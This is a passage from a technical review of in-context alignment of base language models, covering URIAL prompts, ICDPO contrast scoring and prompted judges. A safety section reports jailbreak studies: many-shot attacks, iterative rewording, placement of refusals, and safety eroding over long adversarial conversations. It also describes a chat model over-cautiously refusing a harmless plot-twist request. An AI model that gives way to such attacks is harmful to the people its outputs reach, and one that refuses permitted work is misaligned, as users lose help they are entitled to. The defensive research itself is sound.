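| Answers moved by one place | 5.04 | 1.80 | 6.09 |
| Random answers, different kind of task | 4.13 | 1.74 | 5.69 |

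Answers alone work as well as full question-answer pairs, so the questions in URIAL's demonstrations contribute almost nothing, as long as they match the answers.

Pairing questions with wrong answers, however, does lower the score, by 0.75 points if the answers still have a suitable form and by 2.86 if their form is wrong too. With six examples, the worst versions score close to 1, the lowest possible score. One would expect this of a model that continues patterns. If each answer in the prompt ignores its question, the most likely next answer does too, and more examples make that pattern clearer. Classification avoids the problem because a wrong label is still one of the possible labels.

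Questions alone make the model worse, scoring 5.90 against 6.61 for the bare base model. Every kind of mismatch in the table also lowers the score. Questions alone seemed to work surprisingly well in the first version because 5.90 was compared with 2.93, about half as much. For Mistral, bad demonstrations can lower the score by several times as much as good ones raise it, which is a reason to check a prompt's examples by hand.

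### How many examples?

More good examples help at first. Zhao and colleagues drew random examples from SkillMix, and first-turn scores rose as they went from 3 to 10 to 20. After 30 they found no clear benefit, and on Llama-3.1-8B the scores drifted slightly down beyond 100. AlpacaEval shows the same levelling off, somewhat earlier:

| SkillMix examples | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
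| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Most of Mistral's gain comes from the first example. This partly conflicts with the view of Lin and colleagues, who saw little reason to use more than three examples, though the difference may just be because SkillMix's answers are better.

In translation, summarisation and classification, by contrast, models can keep improving with many more examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model infers the style of response from instruction-following demonstrations, but that the signal is too weak for it to gain much from a large number of them. In other words, a hundred translations are all examples of the same task, but a hundred instructions are different tasks with little in common except how an assistant answers, which a model can pick up quickly.

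One early result doesn't fit this neatly. Adding a list of more questions without answers to URIAL's three full examples raised Mistral's score from about 7.0 to 7.5. Adding the same questions with their answers did worse. Nobody seems to have explained this, and with 80 test questions it may partly be noise.

### Choosing examples by their test score

Zhao and colleagues searched for good examples to add to URIAL's three, instead of adding them at random. They made 100 prompts, each containing URIAL's examples and one of 100 SkillMix examples. They ran MT-Bench on every prompt, with GPT-4-Turbo as a cheaper judge, and kept the best. They then looked for a fifth and a sixth example in the same way, among a smaller group of candidates that had scored well. This is a greedy search, which fixes the best choice at each step and never revisits it. GPT-4 graded the final prompts.

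| Prompt | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B: MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| One example added | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| Two added | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| Three added | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

The search may have overfit the test, because the same 80 questions were used both to choose the examples and to measure the result. Picking the best of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain by itself. If all 100 prompts were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best would still score about 0.38 above the average. Using a different final judge removes some of that luck but not all of it, because greedy decoding gives much the same answers each time, so a prompt that happens to suit those 80 questions will suit them again.

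Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval as a check and concluded that the search did not completely overfit. The results for Llama-3.1-8B support this, since it improved on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but the evidence for Mistral is weaker. The example that raised Mistral's MT-Bench score by half a point lowered its AlpacaEval score, and only the six-example prompt beat plain URIAL on both. Some of the gain is still probably real, because most of the 100 candidates improved the MT-Bench score when added as a fourth example.

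Three random SkillMix examples, without URIAL's, had win rates on AlpacaEval of 12.5% with Mistral and 11.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, well above every prompt in the table, including those found by search. The position of the examples may explain this, because the researchers put the new examples before URIAL's three, so URIAL's stayed closest to the user's question. The result could also be an artefact of the benchmark, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote both SkillMix's answers and AlpacaEval's reference answers.

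Selected examples don't transfer reliably between models either. An earlier search on Mistral, using Evol-Instruct, found three examples that raised Mixtral-8x22B's first-turn score from 8.28 to 8.58, but the first two alone lowered it to 7.79. On a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, the first two raised the score from 5.19 to 5.57, and adding the third lowered it to 5.10. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced URIAL's answers with ones GPT-4 wrote to the same questions. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 did better with the original answers, while the 70B version mostly did better with GPT-4's. A developer who wants the best prompt for a new base model probably has to search again, using questions kept apart from the final test.

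### Two-turn demonstrations

URIAL's clearest weakness was follow-up questions, and changing the examples does help with them. Zhao and colleagues had a language model extend single exchanges by writing a follow-up question and answering it. Turning URIAL's own three examples into two-turn conversations improved scores on both turns. Adding three two-turn SkillMix examples to the usual prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score to 6.43.

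Adding a line of text to label which examples had one turn and which had several raised the second-turn score further, to 6.71 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.88 to 6.31 for Mistral, but sometimes lowered the first-turn score slightly. Six two-turn examples were no better than three, so the benefit of adding more of them also levels off quickly.

### The same prompt on a fine-tuned model

URIAL harms Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 mostly through its examples. Zhao and colleagues report that the full prompt lowers the model's MT-Bench average from 7.55 to 7.21, while the rules alone lower it to 7.48. Their scores for the two turns with the full prompt average 7.03, so one of the figures must be wrong, but with either average the full prompt scores lower than the rules alone.

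The fine-tuned model did worst, at 4.29, when the prompt contained questions without answers. The researchers read its responses and found that it sometimes answered all the questions, including those meant as demonstrations. A fine-tuned model may treat the prompt as a list of requests, which is reasonable for an assistant, whereas a base model treats it as a pattern to continue.

The placement of the examples may also matter. Fine-tuned models learn a chat template, which separates general instructions from the user's messages. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) found that the effect of examples on these models depends on which part contains them. A poor result with URIAL on a fine-tuned model could therefore be partly due to where the examples were placed.

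### How much depends on the format?

Base models can depend heavily on how a prompt ends. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their fine-tuned versions on predicting people's decisions in games such as bargaining over money. The researchers gave each model the rules and the conversation so far, then measured the probabilities it assigned to the words for each possible decision, such as "accept" and "reject".

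Their standard prompt ended with an unfinished JSON object, a common format for structured data, cut off where the decision belonged. With this ending, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid decisions. When the researchers kept the question and history the same but ended the prompt with "Answer:" instead, the share fell below 10%.

The wording of the instructions mattered much less. Shapira and colleagues told the models to act as an expert, a novice, a selfish player or a fair one. With each instruction, the base models still gave enough probability to valid decisions for the comparison to work, and they predicted people's choices better than their fine-tuned versions in at least 92% of comparisons. This resembles the finding that URIAL's rules add little, although choosing one of two words is a much narrower task than writing a helpful answer.

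Base models can work well with unfamiliar markers. They kept their lead with their fine-tuned partners' chat template, as long as the JSON ending stayed in place. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B gave sensible answers when they wrapped a question in ChatML, a chat format it had not been trained on as an assistant. In their tests with examples, ChatML did slightly better than URIAL's headings and fences, perhaps because it marks the boundaries more clearly. A base model seems to need a clear sign that an answer comes next, and a few complete examples provide one whatever the markers look like.

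Some apparent format effects come from the scoring program. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) notes that base models are not trained to keep to an output format, and that scores can change with how the answer is extracted. It used a small language model to extract the final answer from each response without seeing the question, so that the small model could not solve the problem itself.

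## Do the examples make a base model safe?

On simple harmful requests, the URIAL prompt makes a base model much safer. These are Lin and colleagues' scores from 2023, out of 5:

| Model and prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, markers only | 1.57 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 1.97 | 3.32 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved examples | 2.17 | 3.98 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.22 |
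| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | 4.08 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (fine-tuned) | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.92 | 4.57 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (fine-tuned) | 4.75 | 4.36 |
| Llama-2-70B, markers only | 1.50 | 3.70 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with one example | 4.88 | 4.60 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with three examples | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat (fine-tuned) | 5.00 | 4.50 |

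Making a base model larger does not by itself make it safer. Ordinary examples also do little for safety. Retrieved examples raised Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score by almost a full point but left its safety score near the bottom of the scale.

The most surprising result is from Llama-2-70B with one example. It scored 4.88 even though that example is the question about renewable energy and the prompt contains no refusal. The system text's instruction to answer safely and one polite answer were apparently enough to produce that score. Llama-2-7B scored only 4.29 with a worked refusal in its prompt, so how safe the prompt makes a model depends a good deal on the model.

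Going from three examples to eight adds a second safety example, and Llama-2-7B's safety score rises to 4.97 while its helpfulness score falls from 4.22 to 4.08. Its other scores also fall and its answers get shorter, so helpfulness may drop because the extra examples make the model terser rather than more cautious.

The murder-mystery question is a clearer case of over-caution. Llama-2-70B-chat, which had a perfect safety score, refused to suggest a plot twist and offered a scavenger hunt instead. GPT-4 rated this answer 1 for helpfulness. The safety score doesn't measure this kind of mistake, because all 200 requests used to calculate it are harmful, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score.

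### What 200 requests can establish

Half of the requests come from a collection of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, and half from a set of malicious instructions. ChatGPT scored the answers, giving 5 for refusing, redirecting the user or withholding harmful detail, and 1 for promoting harm or giving dangerous instructions. The rise from 1.57 to 4.29 is too large to be due to chance.

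The test is much less informative about rare failures. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.29 would mean about 36 fully unsafe answers out of 200, and 4.97 would mean one or two. Even a model with no failures in 200 tries could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The safety grades also have weaker support than the others in the study, because they came from ChatGPT and the reported human check covered only GPT-4's reasons. Each request is also a single turn, so the test doesn't measure whether the model keeps refusing when a user argues or asks again.

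### Why one refusal might be enough

A single refusal about torturing a friend can hardly teach a model what is harmful. But it might be enough if the base model can already recognise harmful requests and only needs a reason to decline them.

There is decent evidence that a base model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In a fine-tuned chat model, harmful requests shift the hidden states in a particular direction, and this shift controls whether the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that harmful requests also shift the hidden states of four base models in this direction, while harmless requests do not. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model to refuse based on a distinction it already makes. The same paper says that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but *SafeEvo* (2026) found that its base models, which had no training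 after pretraining, refused 15% to 48% of them. Newer base models may have learned to refuse from assistant text in their training data.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* tested the idea more directly by deleting the questions from a four-example version of the URIAL prompt. This removed the harmful question but kept the refusal that answered it. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored about the same as with the full prompt on all six aspects, including safety. The models evidently inferred which requests the refusal suited, though refusals often state their reason, which makes this easier. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Models trained only on answers, some of them refusals, learned to reject unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on question-answer pairs, but they needed more refusals to do so.

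The first words of a reply also affect safety. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) had Olmo-3-7B, a base model, continue replies from fixed openings. They tested 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to stop a computer process. An apologetic opening made the model refuse both kinds. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing. With one, 42.4% of the replies to unsafe requests were harmful. With the other, only 0.2% were, because the model first considered whether the request was acceptable. A refusal demonstration may work largely by making a good opening more likely. If so, the resulting safety is fragile, since it can depend on details as small as punctuation and spacing.

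Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, offer a mathematical account. They treat a language model as a mixture of a harmful writer, with weight λ, and a safe writer, with weight 1 − λ. Each refusal in the prompt is evidence that the safe one is writing. If a refusal is at least e^Δ times as likely to come from the safe writer, then after k refusals the odds of a harmful answer are at most

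λ/(1 − λ) × e^(−kΔ)

Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of harm and each refusal is ten times as likely from the safe writer. The chance of a harmful answer is then 80% with no demonstrations, about 29% with one and about 4% with two. The topic of the refusal doesn't affect the result, which fits URIAL. The account assumes that each writer ignores the rest of the context, which no real model does. By the same reasoning, harmful demonstrations are evidence for the harmful writer.

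### Refusals as a defence

Wei and colleagues also tested refusal demonstrations against attacks designed to get past a model's safety training. They placed one or two refused requests before the user's message, much as URIAL does, and compared this with a written reminder to be safe. They used two attacks on about 500 harmful requests. In one, the attacker adds text developed on other models. In the other, a language model keeps rewording the request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

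| Model | First attack: no defence / reminder / one refusal / two | Second attack: no defence / reminder / one refusal / two |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60% / 39% / 12% / 4% | 59% / 50% / 51% / 48% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21% / 14% / 0% / 0% | 26% / 25% / 16% / 2% |
| Qwen-7B | 35% / 32% / 22% / 21% | 43% / 34% / 14% / 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% / 0% / 0% / 0% | 20% / 16% / 8% / 2% |

Demonstrations mostly work better than the written reminder, just as URIAL's examples do more than its rules. They also did little harm to general performance. With two refusals, Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's rose from 8.89 to 9.24. But the benefit varies widely. Two refusals nearly stopped the first attack on Vicuna and barely slowed the second. The two-writer account doesn't explain this difference. When the attacker could see the weights and develop the added text against the defended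 prompt, two refusals lowered the average success rate only from 65% to 40%.

All four models had already been trained as assistants, so the refusals reinforced behavior their developers had taught them. The experiment doesn't show how well a refusal protects a base model under attack, and assuming the same numbers would be optimistic.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) reports average attack success rates below 10% for Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral models with four safety examples in the context. Its method retrieves examples that suit the attack, which makes sense if a generic refusal example fails to stop some attacks. However, the developer gives up the fixed prefix that reduces the compute needed to serve URIAL.

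A refusal in the context protects the model much better when it comes after the user's request than before it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied attacks that fill the context with harmful material before the real request. One such attack succeeded 63.5% of the time against the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Adding one refusal lowered that rate to 58.0% when it was placed at the start of the context, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% after the user's request. Over eight combinations of attack and test set, a refusal at the end cut the average success rate from 76.7% to 2.8%. It barely increased how often the model refused harmless requests (from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test), whereas a defence based on further training raised that rate to 28.0%.

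The paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt act like brief fine-tuning, and that the final refusal corrects the model's representation of the request. But in a model like Llama, an example placed after the request can't change how the model represented the request. The refusal more likely works because it is the last thing in the context when the model generates its first words.

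This is a problem for URIAL because its refusal example, wherever it appears among the demonstrations, comes before everything the user writes, which is the weak position. Adding another refusal after the question would not suit a base model, which would probably continue as if the exchange were finished and generate a new query.

### Whoever controls the context

Good and bad examples push the model in opposite directions, and the result depends on how many there are of each. Wei and colleagues put one or two refusals at the start of Vicuna's context and harmful examples after them. Two refusals cut the attack's success rate from 8% to 1% when there was one harmful example, but only from 87% to 56% when there were ten. The two-writer account predicts roughly this pattern.

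Bad examples can also affect more than the subject they cover, at least in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that were trained on narrowly bad material, such as insecure code or wrong advice, and then behaved badly in general. Training such a model on a small number of correct answers, even from a different field, suppressed the problem. If a prompt acts like brief fine-tuning, bad answers on one narrow subject in the prompt could make the model's answers on other subjects worse. The size of this effect is hard to infer from training results, because Zhao and colleagues found that the same examples could teach a model different habits when they were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them.

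The URIAL prompt does not change the model's weights, so its effect on safety disappears when someone removes it. A developer can therefore undo a bad prompt by deleting it, while a badly trained model needs more training. But whoever controls the context also largely controls how safely the model behaves. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least enforce its own prefix. Once the weights of a base model are public, anyone can run it without the prompt, so the prompt does not protect against deliberate misuse.

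### Long conversations

Even on a company's own servers, the user writes more and more of the context as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models drifted from their prompted instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the instructions get a shrinking share of the model's attention. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports that safety limits set by a system prompt also lost their effect as the context grew in a community of AI agents, though it relies on a single documented case.

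Safety training doesn't reliably last over the course of a conversation either. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three fine-tuned open models against a persistent hostile user, played by a second copy of the same model. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The study used only two harmful requests and one automatic classifier, so the exact figures may not carry over to other topics. *TAF-MED* (2026) studied 4,000 medical conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. It found unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first answers, 63.0% of answers after one follow-up and 53.1% after a second, so the decline in safety isn't always steady.

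In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, the user's messages generally became milder while the assistant's answers kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. URIAL seems especially vulnerable to this because its program adds each finished exchange to the prompt in the same format as the demonstrations. If the model gives a harmful answer once, that answer becomes another example to imitate, and it is closer to the next question than the original example of a refusal.

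A long conversation can also exceed the model's context window. Llama-2's window holds 4,096 tokens, and the URIAL prompt takes up 1,011 of them. With answers of about 200 words, roughly nine exchanges fill the rest. The program then has to drop some text, and if it drops the oldest first, it removes the rules and the refusal before any of the conversation.

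## Can a prompted base model judge which answers are better?

A base model can rank answers to the same question fairly well if a program compares each answer's probability with and without demonstrations in the context. Asking the model directly which answer is better works much less well, and in the main test of this, its verdicts were often no more accurate than guesses.

### The reward inside DPO

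The comparison of probabilities comes from DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derive its reward from the formula for the ideal tuned model under RLHF:

p_tuned(y | x) = p_reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to question x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [p_tuned(y | x) / p_reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

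Z(x) takes a lot of computation to estimate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one question, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO uses this to train a model directly on people's choices. Given a tuned model and its reference, we can also use the equation to calculate the reward for which the tuned model is optimal, except for the unknown last term.

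Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, replaced the tuned model with the untuned one plus demonstrations, and named the method ICDPO. If d stands for the demonstrations, an answer's score is

S = log p(y | d, x) − log p(y | x)

This is a contrast score: the loss of the answer without demonstrations minus its loss with them.

Song and colleagues justify the swap by citing research that found demonstrations act on a transformer somewhat like a small change to its weights. That result relies on a simplified version of the transformer's attention step. Even an exact result wouldn't show that S measures quality, because the DPO equation holds for almost any pair of models. For example, demonstrations written in pirate slang would define a reward for pirate slang. Whether S measures quality depends on the demonstrations, and only experiments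 can show how well it does.

### How ICDPO picks an answer

1. A program takes two demonstrations from a pool, either at random or by looking for questions similar to the user's.
2. The model reads the demonstrations and the question, and writes three different answers.
3. The program records the log-probability of each answer with the demonstrations, then runs the model again without them to get the other log-probability.
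4. The user gets the answer with the highest S.

The extra scoring takes little compute because the model has already computed the log-probabilities with demonstrations while generating the answers. Song and colleagues also tried four fixed sets of demonstrations, and results stayed close to those with random ones. A server can cache fixed sets, as it does the URIAL prompt.

Suppose the model has written two answers to "Why is the sky blue?", with these invented log-probabilities:

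| Answer | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of the air." | −9.0 | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| "Air scatters blue light more than red." | −20.0 | −14.0 | 6.0 |

The short answer is more probable in both columns, so ranking by probability alone would select it. ICDPO selects the explanation because the demonstrations made it about 400 times as probable, but made the short answer only 1.6 times as probable. The constant β changes how strong a preference the scores imply, but not the ranking. When β is 1, the scores predict that a person would choose the explanation 99.6% of the time, compared with 63% when β is 0.1.

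Song and colleagues define an answer's probability as the sum of its token probabilities, whereas the DPO equation uses their product. This may just be a slip in the notation. If the code does add them, S is no longer the DPO reward, and it gives little weight to the tokens that demonstrations affect most. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 4.6 to the correct score but only 0.099 to a sum.

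### Why the score can't compare different questions

Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the question, they predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model. The derivation therefore lets us rank the two answers about the sky, but not compare either with an answer to a different question, such as one about the sea.

Suppose an easy question and a hard question each have one good answer, with a reward of 5, and one bad answer, with a reward of 0. Let β be 1.

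| | Base model's chance of the good answer | Ideal tuned model's chance | S of the good answer | Missing term, log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90% | 99.9% | 0.10 | 4.90 |
| Hard question | 1% | 60% | 4.09 | 0.91 |

The two good answers deserve the same reward, and adding the missing term back gives 5 for both. Without it, their scores are about 4 points apart. Even a good answer can't gain much probability from tuning or demonstrations if the base model was already likely to give it. So across questions, S largely measures how much difference the demonstrations made. That could be useful for choosing training examples, but using S this way would need a justification other than DPO.

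### How much the scoring adds

Song and colleagues tested ICDPO on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the answers in the demonstrations. A separate reward model scored the resulting answers. For comparison, the dataset's own answers average −11.70 on this scale, and those of Llama-2-7B-chat average 83.57.

| Method | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
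|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −36.54 | −30.72 | −11.82 |
| No demonstrations, Llama-2-chat picks the best answer | −31.04 | −22.82 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrations, one answer | 18.89 | 55.18 | 63.80 |
| ICDPO | 25.56 | 62.27 | 68.81 |
| ICDPO with improved scorer | 28.48 | 63.69 | 71.16 |
| ICDPO with improved scorer and retrieval | 51.56 | 69.66 | 73.59 |
| DPO training | 43.02 | 68.34 | 69.26 |

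ICDPO's scoring adds 5 to 7 points compared with writing a single answer with demonstrations, which is 6% to 11% of ICDPO's total gain over the bare base model. Most of the gain comes from the demonstrations. However, with only three answers to choose from, even a perfect judge might not have added much more. ICDPO also has a huge lead over the method in which Llama-2-chat picks the answer, but that lead is weak evidence about scoring. The comparison is less fair because Llama-2-chat had to choose among answers written without demonstrations.

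The best test of the scorer left out the generation step. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 rank three answers to each of 200 questions and compared its rankings with those of several scorers. The separate reward model's rankings were closest to GPT-4's in most cases, followed by Llama-2-chat's. The contrast score did somewhat worse, though its improved version came close to Llama-2-chat. The model's log-probability with demonstrations, with nothing subtracted, did much worse. Subtraction therefore seems essential, which makes sense because a dull answer can be very probable.

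On AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B won 18.7% of comparisons when using ICDPO and 7.0% when using URIAL, and Mistral-7B won 26.5% and 21.9%. It is hard to know how much of ICDPO's lead is due to scoring, because its demonstrations came from AlpacaEval's own collection of human-annotated answers, while URIAL used its usual three. On Mistral-7B, ICDPO was only 0.2 points ahead of RAIN, a slower method in which the model evaluates its own unfinished answers and rewrites the bad ones.

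### Good demonstrations against bad ones

The improved scorer replaces the model without demonstrations with a model that has deliberately bad ones:

Ŝ = log p(y | good demonstrations, x) − log p(y | bad demonstrations, x)

The good demonstrations are answers that people preferred, with an instruction to be polite, harmless, helpful and honest. The bad ones are answers that people rejected, with an instruction to be offensive, harmful, helpless and misleading. Anything that both prompts make more likely, such as answering at all, cancels out, so the score should depend more on quality. Using both prompts adds 1 to 3 points to ICDPO in the table.

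The improved scorer helps more when the demonstrations are mediocre. An earlier version of the paper, *ICDPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2024), also tested the dataset's original answers as demonstrations. With these, Mistral-7B scored −12.40 using ICDPO, slightly worse than with no demonstrations, and −5.03 using the improved scorer. Adding retrieval lowered the latter to −9.81. Song and colleagues suggest that the score fails when the preferred answers aren't good enough or the rejected ones aren't bad enough, and that choosing more similar examples makes this worse. One would expect this if the demonstrations define the reward.

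However, better answers don't always make better demonstrations. GPT-3.5's answers get a higher reward than Llama-2-chat's, but ICDPO did worse on all three base models when it used them as demonstrations. On Mistral-7B, it scored 53.16 with GPT-3.5's answers and 68.81 with Llama-2-chat's. All three models had a higher loss on GPT-3.5's answers, so Song and colleagues suspect that its style was harder to learn from two examples.

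The same choice of data mostly reverses the comparison with DPO. In the table, ICDPO with both improvements beats DPO training on every model. When both methods used GPT-3.5's answers, DPO scored 95.00 on Llama-2-7B and 86.61 on Mistral-7B, while ICDPO scored 63.42 and 65.88. ICDPO stayed ahead only on LLaMA-7B, the weakest model. The claim that ICDPO competes with preference tuning therefore depends a good deal on whose answers the two methods learn from.

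Song and colleagues also applied the contrast score to models they had trained with DPO, comparing each with its untuned original. Using the score to choose answers raised the average reward in all six cases, by 0.6 to 9.3 points. The score can therefore be useful whether the better model comes from training or from a prompt.

### Asking for a verdict in words

The more obvious way to use a model as a judge is to show it two answers and ask which is better, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama 3 base models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They turned each judgement into a sentence for the model to finish. The prompt gave a question, two responses and a claim that the first response was more helpful and harmless, and ended with "I think this Claim is", which the model had to complete with "True" or "False". In two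 other tests, the model had to judge whether an answer to a maths problem was correct and whether a claim was true.

The base models also had a carefully optimised prompt of the kind Askell and colleagues used to turn a base model into an assistant, but their accuracy was often no better than random guessing on all three tests. This is close to a direct test of whether in-context alignment produces a judge, and the result is discouraging. A likely reason is that conversations with a helpful assistant show how to answer questions but contain no examples of someone comparing two answers.

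Examples of judgements do help. Accuracy rose well above guessing when Wen and colleagues gave the models correctly labelled judgements, either for fine-tuning or in the prompt, where up to 160 fit for the comparison of responses. More surprisingly, the models could produce nearly all of those labels themselves. The researchers' method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that maximises

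U = α × Σ log p(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with about eight examples that have random labels. It then takes one example at a time, lets the base model predict its label from the others, and resolves contradictions, such as A being better than B while B is better than A. It keeps a change that raises U and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, which helps it to escape from a bad start. Starting with no labelled examples gave nearly random results, so even random labels seem to help by showing the model what kind of task it has.

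These labels worked as well as the correct ones on the maths and truthfulness tests. On helpfulness and harmlessness, they worked better than labels from individual human annotators. Wen and colleagues then had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

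A base model can contain much of the information needed to tell which answer is better and still give the wrong verdict when prompted for one. To judge correctly, it must also have already learned the relevant idea of "better". Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and prompted Llama-3-70B only to judge which poem was better. Their method did no better than chance, as they had expected. A contrast score might have an advantage here, because demonstrations full of poems that mention the sun would probably make the model assign higher probability to other such poems. Nobody seems to have compared contrast scores with verbal verdicts using the same base model and the same answers.

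### Do fine-tuned models make better judges?

Developers who want a reliable judge usually train a reward model, starting from either a base model or a fine-tuned one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same set of about 350,000 preference judgements. In most of its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

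| Starting model | Average | Maths | Safety | Questions with many right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Same base after Tülu 3's SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Same base after Tülu 3's full training | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 |
| Meta's fine-tuned version | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Alibaba's fine-tuned version | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

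On average, every fine-tuned starting point beats its base model, although Tülu 3's SFT lowered the maths score and Alibaba's fine-tuning lowered the safety score. Much of the advantage comes from questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. Without those questions, the lead over the base model falls from 7.9 points to 5.1 for Meta's fine-tuned model and from 5.1 to 2.7 for Alibaba's.

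These reward models all had further training, so they aren't prompted base models. But the results suggest that fine-tuning a model as an assistant teaches it something about judging that even hundreds of thousands of comparisons don't fully replace, so two demonstrations are unlikely to replace it either.

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark isn't necessarily good for training, either. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models in reinforcement learning, always starting from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of general tests. Reward models built on Meta's fine-tuned Llama scored about 70 on the benchmark but raised this average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Several built on Tülu models scored lower on the benchmark but raised the average to about 60. The researchers conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the one it trains.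 A prompted base model would meet this condition if its scores were used to train that same base model. But the study also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own family, so a prompted base model might score its own answers a little too high. ICDPO's experiments don't address this, because they use the scores only to choose among finished answers.

### Majority votes after a single example

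A model can also produce a training signal by voting, without judging any answers. It answers a question many times, and reinforcement learning treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. Wang and Heckel (2026) add a short step before this, in which the model practises on one example with a known answer (*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*).

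When they left out that step, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark for diagnosing patients from their history, examinations and test results. Its accuracy was 25.0%. Voting rewards answers that agree with each other, and a model's answers always agree if it gives every patient the same diagnosis. Wen and colleagues' rule against contradictions is meant to prevent a similar shortcut, in which every example gets the same label.

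The practice step wasn't always necessary. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, voting alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the single example alone did, though using both worked best. The model was already good at maths, so its most common answer was probably right often enough to learn from.

Wang and Heckel trained on their one example with reinforcement learning, for 100 rounds in the maths experiments, which changes the model's weights. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence that one demonstration in a prompt can make a base model's own signals usable. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with the example in the prompt to find out whether that also prevents the collapse. Even if it does, voting needs short answers that a program can match, so it wouldn't help to judge the open-ended replies that URIAL produces.

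## Do a prompted model's scores help select training data?

There appears to be no published test of whether URIAL helps to select training data. In the closest experiments, a model is given three trusted examples before it scores each candidate example, and training then gives more weight to the candidates that the trusted examples made easier to predict. This works well for making a model's answers resemble the trusted ones. But the three trusted examples vary by candidate, and the Llama models that did the scoring were already assistants rather than base models. With URIAL's three fixed answers, the same score would probably depend more on a candidate's style than on its content.

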